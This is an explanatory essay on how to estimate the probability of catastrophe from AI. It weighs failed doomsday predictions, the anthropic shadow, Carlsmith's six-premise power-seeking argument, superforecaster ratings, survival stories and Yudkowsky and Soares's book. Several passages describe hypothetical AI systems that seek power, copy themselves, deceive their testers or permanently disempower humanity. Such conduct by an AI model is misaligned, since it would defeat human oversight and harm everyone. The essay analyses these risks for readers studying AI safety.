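After Mowshowitz's reply, the decision argument still holds conditionally. If restraint has little chance of working and holding back would hand AGI to someone more dangerous, going ahead is the better choice even at a p(doom) of 50%. Mowshowitz accepts that there may be no way out, and says that people should then go ahead with heavy hearts, without pretending that a risk of 50% is undefined "and therefore almost zero". But he rejects the condition, because he doubted that China could make real progress without imitating American work and thought that treating agreement as hopeless would make the race faster and less safe. In September 2026, The Irish Times reported, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run rival AI companies, both backed calls to slow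 the pace of development. That is some evidence that restraint was possible all along, though a public call commits neither of them to anything and is little evidence about China.

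## Failed doomsday predictions and the coffee comparison

Cowen used the history of the printing press to argue that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. Others conclude from similar history that people always fear new technology and are nearly always wrong. Pessimists Archive, a website of old newspaper clippings, documents alarm about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. Marc Andreessen, whose p(doom) is 0%, cited it in his essay *AI Will Save the World* to argue that the current alarm about AI fits this pattern. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wondered whether warnings of human extinction from AI would one day appear there too, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has called the site invaluable.

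A 2024 online thread recounted how people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe, and suggested that fears of AI were similarly misplaced. If Tom took up this argument, he would go from telling Ruth that nobody knows to telling her that people who sounded like her have been wrong before. That could be evidence, but its strength depends on how he picked his examples.

### What the coffee argument could prove

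Scott Alexander found the inference so weak that he suspected he had misunderstood it. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he compared it to concluding that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Then he noticed that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had admired this as a warning against calling superintelligence impossible, so he looked for an interpretation under which both arguments made sense.

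These examples might be existence proofs, because a single case is enough to show that an alarm, or the dismissal of one, can be wrong. That refutes only people who claim 100% certainty, and few do. Alexander doubts that it should even make anyone humbler, since a person can know that somebody won the lottery last week and still be very sure of losing.

The coffee example might instead work by reminding the listener of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and of a general tendency to worry about nothing. But another speaker can bring up dangers that people worried about too little, such as tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. To draw a conclusion from either set of examples, someone has to show whether false alarms or ignored dangers are more common. Alexander places this task somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible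 in principle", and admits that insisting on it would rule out most ordinary discussion.

On the remaining reading, coffee is one small piece of evidence, like Russia's good tanks in a prediction of who will win a war. Its weight depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose Ruth thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of past alarms were false. If Tom draws one alarm at random from a complete list and it proves false, her credence in the 90% figure should rise from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. If he went looking for a false alarm, as people who bring up coffee nearly always have, she learns nothing, because he would have found one either way.

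A complete and fair count of past alarms could supply a starting estimate. If 95 in 100 had been false, someone who knew only that people were alarmed about AI would start with a 5% chance that the alarm was true. She would still need to look at the reasons for this particular alarm, as a doctor who knows that most headaches are harmless still examines the patient.

### Whether the worriers were wrong

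Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings and queens feared that coffee houses would foster revolution, and Alexander points out that people did organise in them, which contributed to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

In 2025 *The Doomers Were Right*, a post by the blogger algon33, asked the same question about a longer list, which included books, looms, television, gay marriage, the acceptance of single mothers and Dungeons & Dragons. It concluded that past worriers had predicted the effects of change better than most technology enthusiasts assume. It found their slippery-slope arguments in particular to be correct, because one change did lead to the next. But it also said that none of these things had all the dangers people warned of, and that they brought many benefits.

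The list has the same weakness as the coffee thread, since its author chose the cases. On the list, a worrier also counts as right if the feared change happened, even if most people now welcome it. Someone who warned in 1950 that tolerance of single mothers would lead to tolerance of gay couples was correct, but few readers today would call the result a harm. The loom is a clearer case of harm. Mother Jones' *Yes, Luddites Were Wrong. So Was Thomas Malthus* (2013) argues that many of the 19th-century workers who feared for their livelihoods were right in the short term but wrong in the long term, because machines eventually raised productivity so much that there were jobs for everyone.

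None of these people predicted the end of humanity. The investor Sarah Guo has said that people once thought everything from trains to electricity was the end of the world, but Victorian doctors feared that trains would cause an epidemic of "railway madness" among passengers. Whether or not past alarms proved right, most were about harms that societies can survive, so they are weak evidence about a warning of extinction.

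The people giving the warning also differ. The Strategy Unit's *We've Been Here Before* (2026) treats today's anxieties about AI as part of a long history. It adds that some of the most serious concerns came from the field's founders, including Norbert Wiener, the mathematician whose work on feedback in the 1940s and 1950s underlies much of modern AI. Their expertise doesn't make the warning true, but it makes them less comparable to a king who disliked coffee houses.

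### The record of doomsday predictions

A narrower version of the argument avoids these problems by counting only predictions of human extinction, every one of which has failed. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post that collects replies to this argument, accepts it as a legitimate but weak induction. Most of the failed predictions were religious, and the post includes a short survey by Will Petillo of those that many relevant experts supported. Of the four he lists, the Malthusian crisis, in which population would outrun food, didn't happen. He considers the other three (the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war) real dangers that people have wholly or mostly averted so far.

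Petillo worked from memory and had only four cases. Scientists do not generally expect the ozone hole or climate change to cause extinction. It is also hard to tell from the outcome alone whether a disaster was averted or was never going to happen. Chemists can say that the ozone danger was real because they know how chlorine compounds destroy ozone. Without that knowledge, either side could cite the ozone layer's survival as support.

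The record of failed predictions also has the same gap as the collider's safety analysis, since nobody could survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom described the general problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) and argued that survival alone can't show that our surroundings are safe. Researchers call the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow.

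Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, showed that this conclusion goes too far. He imagines Jack, a late member of a long line of generations, each of which faced some chance of a volcanic eruption that would certainly have ended life. Once Jack knows that he is in the thousandth generation, learning that there were no fatal eruptions gives him no further evidence. But the fact that the line lasted a thousand generations is strong evidence that such eruptions are rare. An observer on Mars, who would have been alive either way, should draw the same conclusion from the same facts.

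In a discussion that Rose (2024) opened on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called trammell worked through examples of how survival should change our estimates of risk. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction in each period is equally likely to be 50% or zero. After surviving one period, she should lower her credence in the 50% hypothesis from 1/2 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1/3, just as she would if the danger were rain and the day had stayed dry. Alexander, who joined the discussion, concluded that the anthropic shadow might still exist if there are many inhabited planets and one accepts some strange assumptions about which observers to count.

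The record of failed prophecies is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it isn't worthless. Everybody already knew that no prediction of extinction had come true, because people still exist. If a thousand prophets predict that the world will end in the same year and it doesn't, their failures count as one piece of evidence about the world, and their number shows only how readily people make such predictions.

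Humanity's survival is good evidence that the dangers it has always faced are small. If natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes had a 1% chance of ending humanity each century, the chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, roughly the age of our species, would be about two in a billion. The evidence is much weaker for newer dangers. If nuclear war had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of lasting 80 years would still be about 45%, so eight decades of survival are only weak evidence against a risk that high. Humanity has no record of surviving alongside AI systems more capable than people.

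Records of smaller disasters don't have this gap, because people survive to write them down. Alexander mentions the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as cases where predictions of mass death came true. Thomas finds that even for events with a 10% chance of ending all life, the rate survivors observe is close to the true one. We can therefore learn a good deal from the past about how often wars and plagues kill millions, and such a count refutes the idea that predictions of disaster always fail.

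### Inventions or successor species

Applying such records to AI requires choosing a class of events to which AI belongs. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander offered two classes, counting about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture in one and about a dozen more intelligent successor species in the other. Such counts can be turned into estimates with a rule from the French mathematician Laplace, which gives an outcome that occurred s times in n trials a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next trial. The rule avoids the implausible figures of exactly 0% and 100%.

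| Reference class | Cases | Cases that ended in displacement | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | 100 | 0 | about 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | about 93% |

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the species class is the right one ends up with an estimate of about 10%. If she puts that chance at 1%, her estimate is about 2%, and if she puts it at 50%, her estimate is about 47%. The estimate nearly matches the chance she gives the species class, and neither row of the table contains any information about how to choose a class.

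Both reference classes also have faults. No earlier invention could make its own plans, so a hundred of them are weak evidence about one that might. In the other class, some of the dozen cases may not be displacements, because the earlier population may have slowly evolved into its successor. In the rest, wild populations competed for the same food and land, and nobody had designed or tested the newcomers. LessWrong users call trading reference classes like this "reference class tennis", and Alexander thinks that choosing a base rate is as hard as answering the question any other way.

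People who choose a reference class for AI carefully base the choice on arguments about what AI systems will be able to do, and why. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, groups AI with electricity and the internet as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and objects to treating it as a separate species. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts instead from the view that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for controlling the world, and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire.

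*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, and finds seven chains from six speakers in which AI succeeds humanity. The steps are roughly that AI systems match people across most kinds of thinking, people become unnecessary and start to slow things down, the systems copy themselves and operate without help, and they take over the dominant position. Someone who accepts each step has a reason to use species as the reference class. Someone who thinks AI systems will go on depending on people for electricity, repairs and instructions has a reason to use inventions instead. Evidence about machines and institutions can bear on this disagreement.

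Even if past inventions are the right comparison for AI, that wouldn't settle what to do. In another essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees that technology has been a great bet, but adds that nobody should stake everything on one bet, however good. Suppose a society takes ten gambles, each with an even chance of going badly. If the losses are survivable, it can expect to lose about five and keep the gains from the rest. If any loss would be fatal, it has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving all ten. A good record with survivable technologies is therefore a reason to take more survivable gambles, but not potentially fatal ones.

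### "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen"

People once took a correct result in nuclear physics as reassurance about conditions it didn't cover. In 1940 *Scientific American* published J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". The public had heard that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, that those neutrons could split more atoms, and that experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. Harrington described a French experiment in which the reaction began and then died out because the released neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The French team cautioned that this might hold only for their set-up, a large mass of uranium under water, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

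Two years later physicists in Chicago built a reactor that kept the reaction going, and in 1945 two atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, explains what went wrong in a blog post, *Don’t Worry*. The experiment was sound, but engineers could change its conditions. They slowed the neutrons with a moderator to make a reactor, and for a bomb they used material that fast neutrons can split. Sandberg writes that this kind of extrapolation could hold if nobody can change the conditions, if the result carries over smoothly to new ones, or if the impossibility is relevant to the risk. He sees the same mistake in the claim that AI is safe because it is unreliable. AI systems may always make things up, he writes, but people do too, and people can be dangerous.

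By Alexander's standard, one failed reassurance doesn't show that reassurances usually fail, and another from nuclear physics has held so far. Some physicists in the American bomb project feared that an explosion might set off a reaction throughout the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller found that the reaction would die out. They had analyzed the conditions that people feared, whereas the French result concerned conditions that engineers were about to change. The fears of 1940 were also only partly right, since a bomb could destroy a city but not the planet.

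### Alarms about earlier models

Alexander opens *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) with a story about a doctor who doesn't know whether 100 mg of an experimental drug is safe and advises a patient against it. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction if the thing hasn't happened yet.

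Alexander had in mind SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to test the largest AI models for safety. Opponents said that people worried about AI had raised alarms about models trained with 10²³ computing operations, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵, and had been wrong each time. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, for instance if it still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in the year 2500. If it does become dangerous at some unknown point, the first few checks will probably find nothing.

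A false alarm should count more against a warner who gave disaster a higher probability. Suppose one theory puts the chance of disaster at 2% for each new step, a rival theory puts it at zero, and a listener starts with equal credence in both. After three safe steps, her credence in the first theory should be about 48.5%. If the first theory had put the chance at 90%, her credence in it should be about 0.1% after the same three steps.

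Alexander illustrates a limit of his argument with Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will cancel elections and rule as dictators. That outcome does not become more likely with each election, whereas death becomes more likely with age and poisoning with a larger dose. Listeners should therefore start from a fixed probability, raise it if they trust Penny, and return to the original figure as her failed predictions discredit her.

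People disagree about whether AI is more like the drug or like Penny's elections. It is hard to doubt that AI will become powerful, but it doesn't follow that people must lose control of it at some level of power, the way a patient must die at some dose. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that each safe generation of AI helps, because defenders with many well-understood models could stop a somewhat stronger one. Another answered that this works only if the defenders' models are trustworthy and their owners cooperate.

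Another reader asked when someone should stop believing that something is inevitable. In reply, one commenter imagined being 99% sure that an event will happen on one of the next thousand days, each equally likely. If it doesn't happen on the first day, that confidence barely changes, but after 990 days without it, the odds that it will ever happen are about even. Alexander similarly answered that if Fidel Castro had lived to 110, people should hardly have begun to suspect that he was immortal, but at 150 they should have considered it. It is harder to say when to become suspicious of predictions about AI, because there is no equivalent of a mortality table for them.

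Nadia and Oskar both warn about a series of AI models. Nadia says in advance that models are safe until they can run a company for a month without help, and that each model beyond that point has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Oskar says that every new model has a 30% chance of causing one. A listener considers each warning separately and starts with a credence of 0.5 that it is right and 0.5 that the models are harmless. The first five models fall below Nadia's threshold and the sixth crosses it. None of the six causes a disaster.

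| Warner | Chance claimed for each of models 1–5 | Chance claimed for model 6 | Credence after five safe models | Credence after a safe sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0% | 30% | 50% | 41% |
| Oskar | 30% | 30% | 14% | 11% |

Oskar's theory gave five safe models a probability of 0.7⁵, or 0.17, against 1 for the alternative, so the credence in his theory falls to 0.17/1.17. Nadia's theory and the alternative both predicted exactly what happened, so the credence in hers doesn't change. Just before the sixth model, someone listening to Nadia should put the chance of disaster at 15%, and someone listening to Oskar should put it at about 4%, although Nadia and Oskar make the same prediction about that model. If a third person claimed only a 2% chance of disaster for every model, the credence in that theory would still be 47% after six safe models.

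A warner can also gain credibility before any disaster. Suppose Nadia had also given an 80% chance that models would start to deceive their testers before they reached her threshold, while someone who thinks the models harmless gave it 40%. If they do start, the listener's credence in Nadia should rise from 50% to 67%. David Manheim, a researcher who works on AI risk, says that something like this keeps happening, with people spelling out red lines that AI systems then cross. A person who names no thresholds or signs can never turn out wrong, but can't earn any credit either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run a company that builds tools for AI developers, and they say that critics regularly tell them their work will destroy the world.

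Nadia's advantage lasts only as long as she keeps to her threshold. If the sixth model proves safe and she moves the threshold to two months, and later to six months, each safe model beyond the latest threshold multiplies the odds on her theory by 0.7, just as every safe model does to the odds on Oskar's.

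## Arguments with many steps: Carlsmith's estimate and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

People who think that no reference class fits AI can instead estimate the danger by listing what would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, judging how likely each step is, and combining the judgements. Tom objects to this too. He tells Ruth that her story has half a dozen uncertain steps, so the whole story must be very improbable.

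He is relying on a sound rule. If a catastrophe happens only when A, B and C all happen, its probability is

P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Every factor below 1 makes the product smaller. An outcome like this is conjunctive, meaning that many things must all happen for it to occur. An outcome is disjunctive if any one of several things is enough.

The number of steps settles little by itself, though. Ruth reaches her desk on a Tuesday only if her alarm rings, she wakes up, her car starts, the bridge is open, nobody crashes into her and the office has power. She almost always arrives, because each step is about 99% likely. Modest differences in the steps produce large differences in the result:

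| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.0002 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Tom's conclusion therefore also depends on the steps being fairly improbable even when the earlier ones have happened, and on no other route leading to the same outcome. He can check this only by examining the steps.

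### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith did examine them. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, when he made *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* public in April 2021. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. His worry was that such systems would seek power because it helps with almost any goal. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. By 2070:

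1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
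5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith took account of how the premises depend on one another. He thought the fourth premise became much more likely if the second and third were true, because companies would then probably be building dangerous systems that were tempting to use. He still gave it a 35% chance of being false, mainly because he expected smaller accidents first and thought people might respond to them. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to prevent a trillion-dollar loss, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

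He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. Low guesses for every premise gave about 1%, high guesses gave about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Fairly small changes to the probabilities can produce an increase of that size. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the product. Someone who now considers the first two premises settled and accepts Carlsmith's other figures also gets about 10%.

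Carlsmith shared some of Tom's unease. The picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He tried to allow for that in the probabilities he reported, so a reader who lowers his 5% estimate because the story is so specific counts the same doubt twice.

### The superforecasters' ratings

Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* says that 21 took part. They first answered alone, then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, and finished revising their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith reported the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

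| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficult | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all come true. But given those three, he put the chance of the remaining three at about 25%, while the superforecasters' medians for them multiply to 0.5%. The sixth premise explains little of the gap, because replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of all six of their medians only to 0.5%. Most of the disagreement is about whether people would stop misaligned AI systems, either before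 or after those systems had done enormous damage.

When the superforecasters estimated the whole chain directly, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. That need not be an error, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people rate two steps, one giving 0.9 and 0.5, another 0.5 and 0.9, and the third 0.5 and 0.5. The median for each step is 0.5, and multiplying those gives 0.25, but two of the three people have an overall estimate of 0.45, so that is the overall median. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI exists by 2070, and a 40% chance that it will exist by then. The 6% forecast has a later deadline than Carlsmith's estimate and doesn't require his six premises.

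Carlsmith hadn't moved far toward the superforecasters' view. The written arguments in their reviews hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to defer to forecasts given without arguments on long-range questions, where superforecasters' record is less proven. He had already allowed in his own figure for the many thoughtful people who worried less than he did. He also considered the sixth premise largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority.

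The superforecasters' lower numbers did move Carlsmith somewhat. Anyone who would become more worried on seeing higher numbers from other people should become less worried on seeing lower ones. The size of the change depends on which numbers he expected. Suppose he had put the danger at 10%, thought there was a 25% chance that the superforecasters would agree with him or go higher, and would then have moved to 16%. Lower numbers should take him to 8%, because 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 8 = 10. Carlsmith thought he would have expected the lower numbers, so they should have moved him only a little.

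His weakest reason is that the written arguments did not persuade him. He acknowledged that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in weighing considerations everyone already knows, which is hard to put into an argument. A forecaster with good judgement can still write an unconvincing review.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had objected to this way of estimating years earlier. The multiple-stage fallacy, as he calls it, is to list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, and multiply them into a small number. People can make almost any outcome look unlikely this way, including ones that go on to happen. The main example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about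 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. With a 50% chance at each of the last two, his overall chance would have been 25%, but on prediction markets it was 75%.

Silver may have been right that Trump's nomination was unlikely in advance. Yudkowsky argues that Silver's mistake was to estimate Trump's chances in the later stages as they looked in August, without asking what he would believe about Trump after seeing him win the earlier ones. Silver knew he needed conditional probabilities, but it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and to change one's mind enough each time.

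The effect can be very large. Suppose an observer in August thought Republican voters were equally likely to have a lasting attachment to Trump, which would give him a 0.9 probability of winning each stage, or only a passing interest, which would give him a 0.1 probability. Each stage taken alone then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying six of them gives 0.016. But a win in the first stage would be strong evidence of a lasting attachment and would raise the probability of winning the second to 0.82. After two wins, the probability of winning the third would be 0.89, and for later stages it would be close to 0.9. Because all six stages depend on how attached the voters are, the probability of winning them all is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 0.27. This is seventeen times the figure obtained by treating the stages as independent.

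Carlsmith's premises may have shared causes too. In a world where AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, companies deployed them despite the danger and governments failed to act on earlier accidents. Anyone rating the fifth premise has to picture those governments, which would probably be worse at controlling AI than people now expect governments to be. If the superforecasters pictured today's governments instead, their 5% is too low. They may equally have expected a disaster on this scale to provoke a worldwide crackdown. Carlsmith considered that possible, and noted that high-profile accidents had reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. The survey asked the forecasters whether multiplying their probabilities gave a different answer from a direct estimate, but we can't tell from a median which picture they had in mind.

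Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people leave out alternative routes to an outcome. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. Carlsmith accepted that his product was a lower bound, since less capable systems might seek power, or someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out scenarios in which people use AI to seize power, and scenarios in which misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

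Yudkowsky also observes that people prefer middling probabilities, so a sceptic who wants a low answer can keep adding stages. One check is whether splitting a step changes the total. If a step has a probability of 0.8, splitting it into two equally likely steps should give each about 0.89 (0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8). A person who gives each 0.8 has lowered the total to 0.64 without any new evidence. Carlsmith tried the reverse, combining his six premises into three, which he rated at 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%, though he admitted the test was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the six.

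Yudkowsky's example of the fallacy at its worst was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the chance that freezing the dead will allow them to be revived. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he wasn't a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted the answer to be high enough for him to sign up. He agreed that conditioning is difficult and that people should trust such estimates less because of it. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates at each stage, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total. Two bad examples don't show that a method usually fails. But businesses can check their stage estimates against thousands of customers, and nobody can do that for the stages of an AI catastrophe.

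Kaufman is right about the mathematics, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. The fallacy is putting the wrong numbers into the rule, so anyone who accuses Carlsmith of it has to say which of his numbers are wrong.

### Counting the ways to survive

Philosophers and AI researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who thought that survival was the outcome that required many things to go right. Researchers must solve alignment, companies must use the solution, governments must enforce it, and several other conditions must hold. If there are six such requirements and each is 80% likely to be met, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The same arithmetic applies to Langosco's default-failure situations. Tom's rule about long chains implies that the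 outcome needing fewer things to happen is more likely, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about which outcome that is.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also started from survival, but counted ways to achieve it. They asked what a person must believe in order to think that humanity will survive, and found four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
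- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

On this account, humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail. Each story faces its own difficulty. The money and talent going into AI count against a technical plateau. A ban needs the agreement of countries that would each gain by breaking it. Competition for resources, and people's plans to control AI systems, would bring the systems' goals into conflict with human ones. Oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time, and fallible people would run it. Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years. They define failing to survive as extinction, a drastic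 and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count AI systems taking political control while leaving people free in their personal lives.

To get a p(doom), they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They work through several imaginary raters:

| Rater | Technical plateau succeeds | Cultural plateau succeeds | Alignment succeeds | Oversight succeeds | Probability of destruction |
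|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5%, unless someone can justify great confidence in particular stories. A person who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still have to give alignment and oversight a combined chance above 75% to keep the danger below 5%.

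The calculation has the same form as Carlsmith's, since the probability of catastrophe is again a product, and denying any of his premises gives a survival story. The table can't establish a figure of 5% either, because the strong optimist's row is calculated by the same rule as the others. But listing survival stories shifts the burden of argument to the sceptic. A sceptic can call each of Carlsmith's premises speculative and stop there, but when given the survival stories has to say which one will come true, and that prediction is speculative too.

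The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that the two methods also err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's kind of argument gives too low a figure if it omits a way for AI to destroy humanity, while survival stories give too high a figure if they omit a way to survive. His example of a way to survive is a world with many superhuman systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He proposes using Carlsmith's kind of argument for a lower bound and survival stories for an upper bound. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of them would be wrong.

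Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle and were happy to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story. Giving it a probability of 50% would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. But they doubted that their method overestimates by much. They compared it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. It would be strange if he stayed away for a reason missing from the list. This comparison makes their method look better than it is, because people have plenty of experience of guests not turning up but none of a civilisation surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. Dung's bounds also hold only if their input probabilities are accurate. And Carlsmith's 5% covers the years to 2070, while the survival stories cover millennia, so the two can't serve as a range without adjustment.

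### Near-certainty and negligible risk

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, everyone will die. They say training doesn't reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, just as evolution, which favours having many children, produced people who use contraception. In their view, a superintelligence would have strange goals that humans could obstruct, and it would be able to remove the humans. Engineers could test their methods only on weaker systems, and the methods would then have to work the first time they were used on a system that could kill everyone.

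The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five places where the argument might fail. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, and 30% that ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned. He gave 30% that deliberate alignment work then also fails, about even odds that frightening accidents don't lead to a ban, and 80% that the AI is able to kill everyone. These rounded figures multiply to about 3%. His own total was 2.6%, which corresponds to a chance of about 40% that accidents don't lead to a ban.

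He also made a more general point against the book. Even someone who thinks each of the five steps is 90% likely to go badly arrives at only 59% overall. To reach 99%, each step has to be about 99.8% likely, given the earlier ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the steps aren't separate, because most of them become nearly certain together if the AI is far more capable than everyone who might stop it. This reply is coherent, but it means they have to be nearly certain that the first superintelligence anyone builds will be that capable.

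The objection to near-certainty is therefore a good one, but it doesn't show that the risk is negligible. Someone who gives the book's argument a 60% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the danger at 3%, ends up at about 61%, because 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.03 is 0.606. If she came to think the argument was completely refuted, she would still put the danger at 3%. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% estimate came from his own judgements about training, research and accidents. The general point about five steps doesn't support that estimate for a reader who rejects those judgements.

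A commenter objected that his mistakes about the five steps would probably be correlated, and the same formula shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he has misjudged AI in general, so that each step is really 90% likely to go badly. His estimate should then be 0.1 × 0.59 + 0.9 × 0.026, or about 8%. He noticed the same asymmetry himself. In his example, a person whose estimate is 1% gives that figure a weight of 90%, an estimate of 30% a weight of 2%, and an estimate of zero a weight of 8%. Her estimate should rise to 1.5%, although she considers zero four times as likely to be right as 30%.

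Bentham's Bulldog didn't find 2.6% reassuring. He compared it to being a passenger in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel, and wanted far more work on preventing an AI catastrophe. He agrees with the book that the danger is serious, but thinks the difference between their estimates affects what people should do. Those who believe doom is certain without a ban will put everything into getting one, while he thinks alignment research could well succeed.

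### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues instead argue that the book's theory of alien goals is "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes predictions about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that the training data never covered, and the systems rarely, if ever, turn out to be plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training rewards chatbots for seeming friendly, so their friendliness is weak evidence of what goes on inside them. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anyone. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence nobody should believe it.

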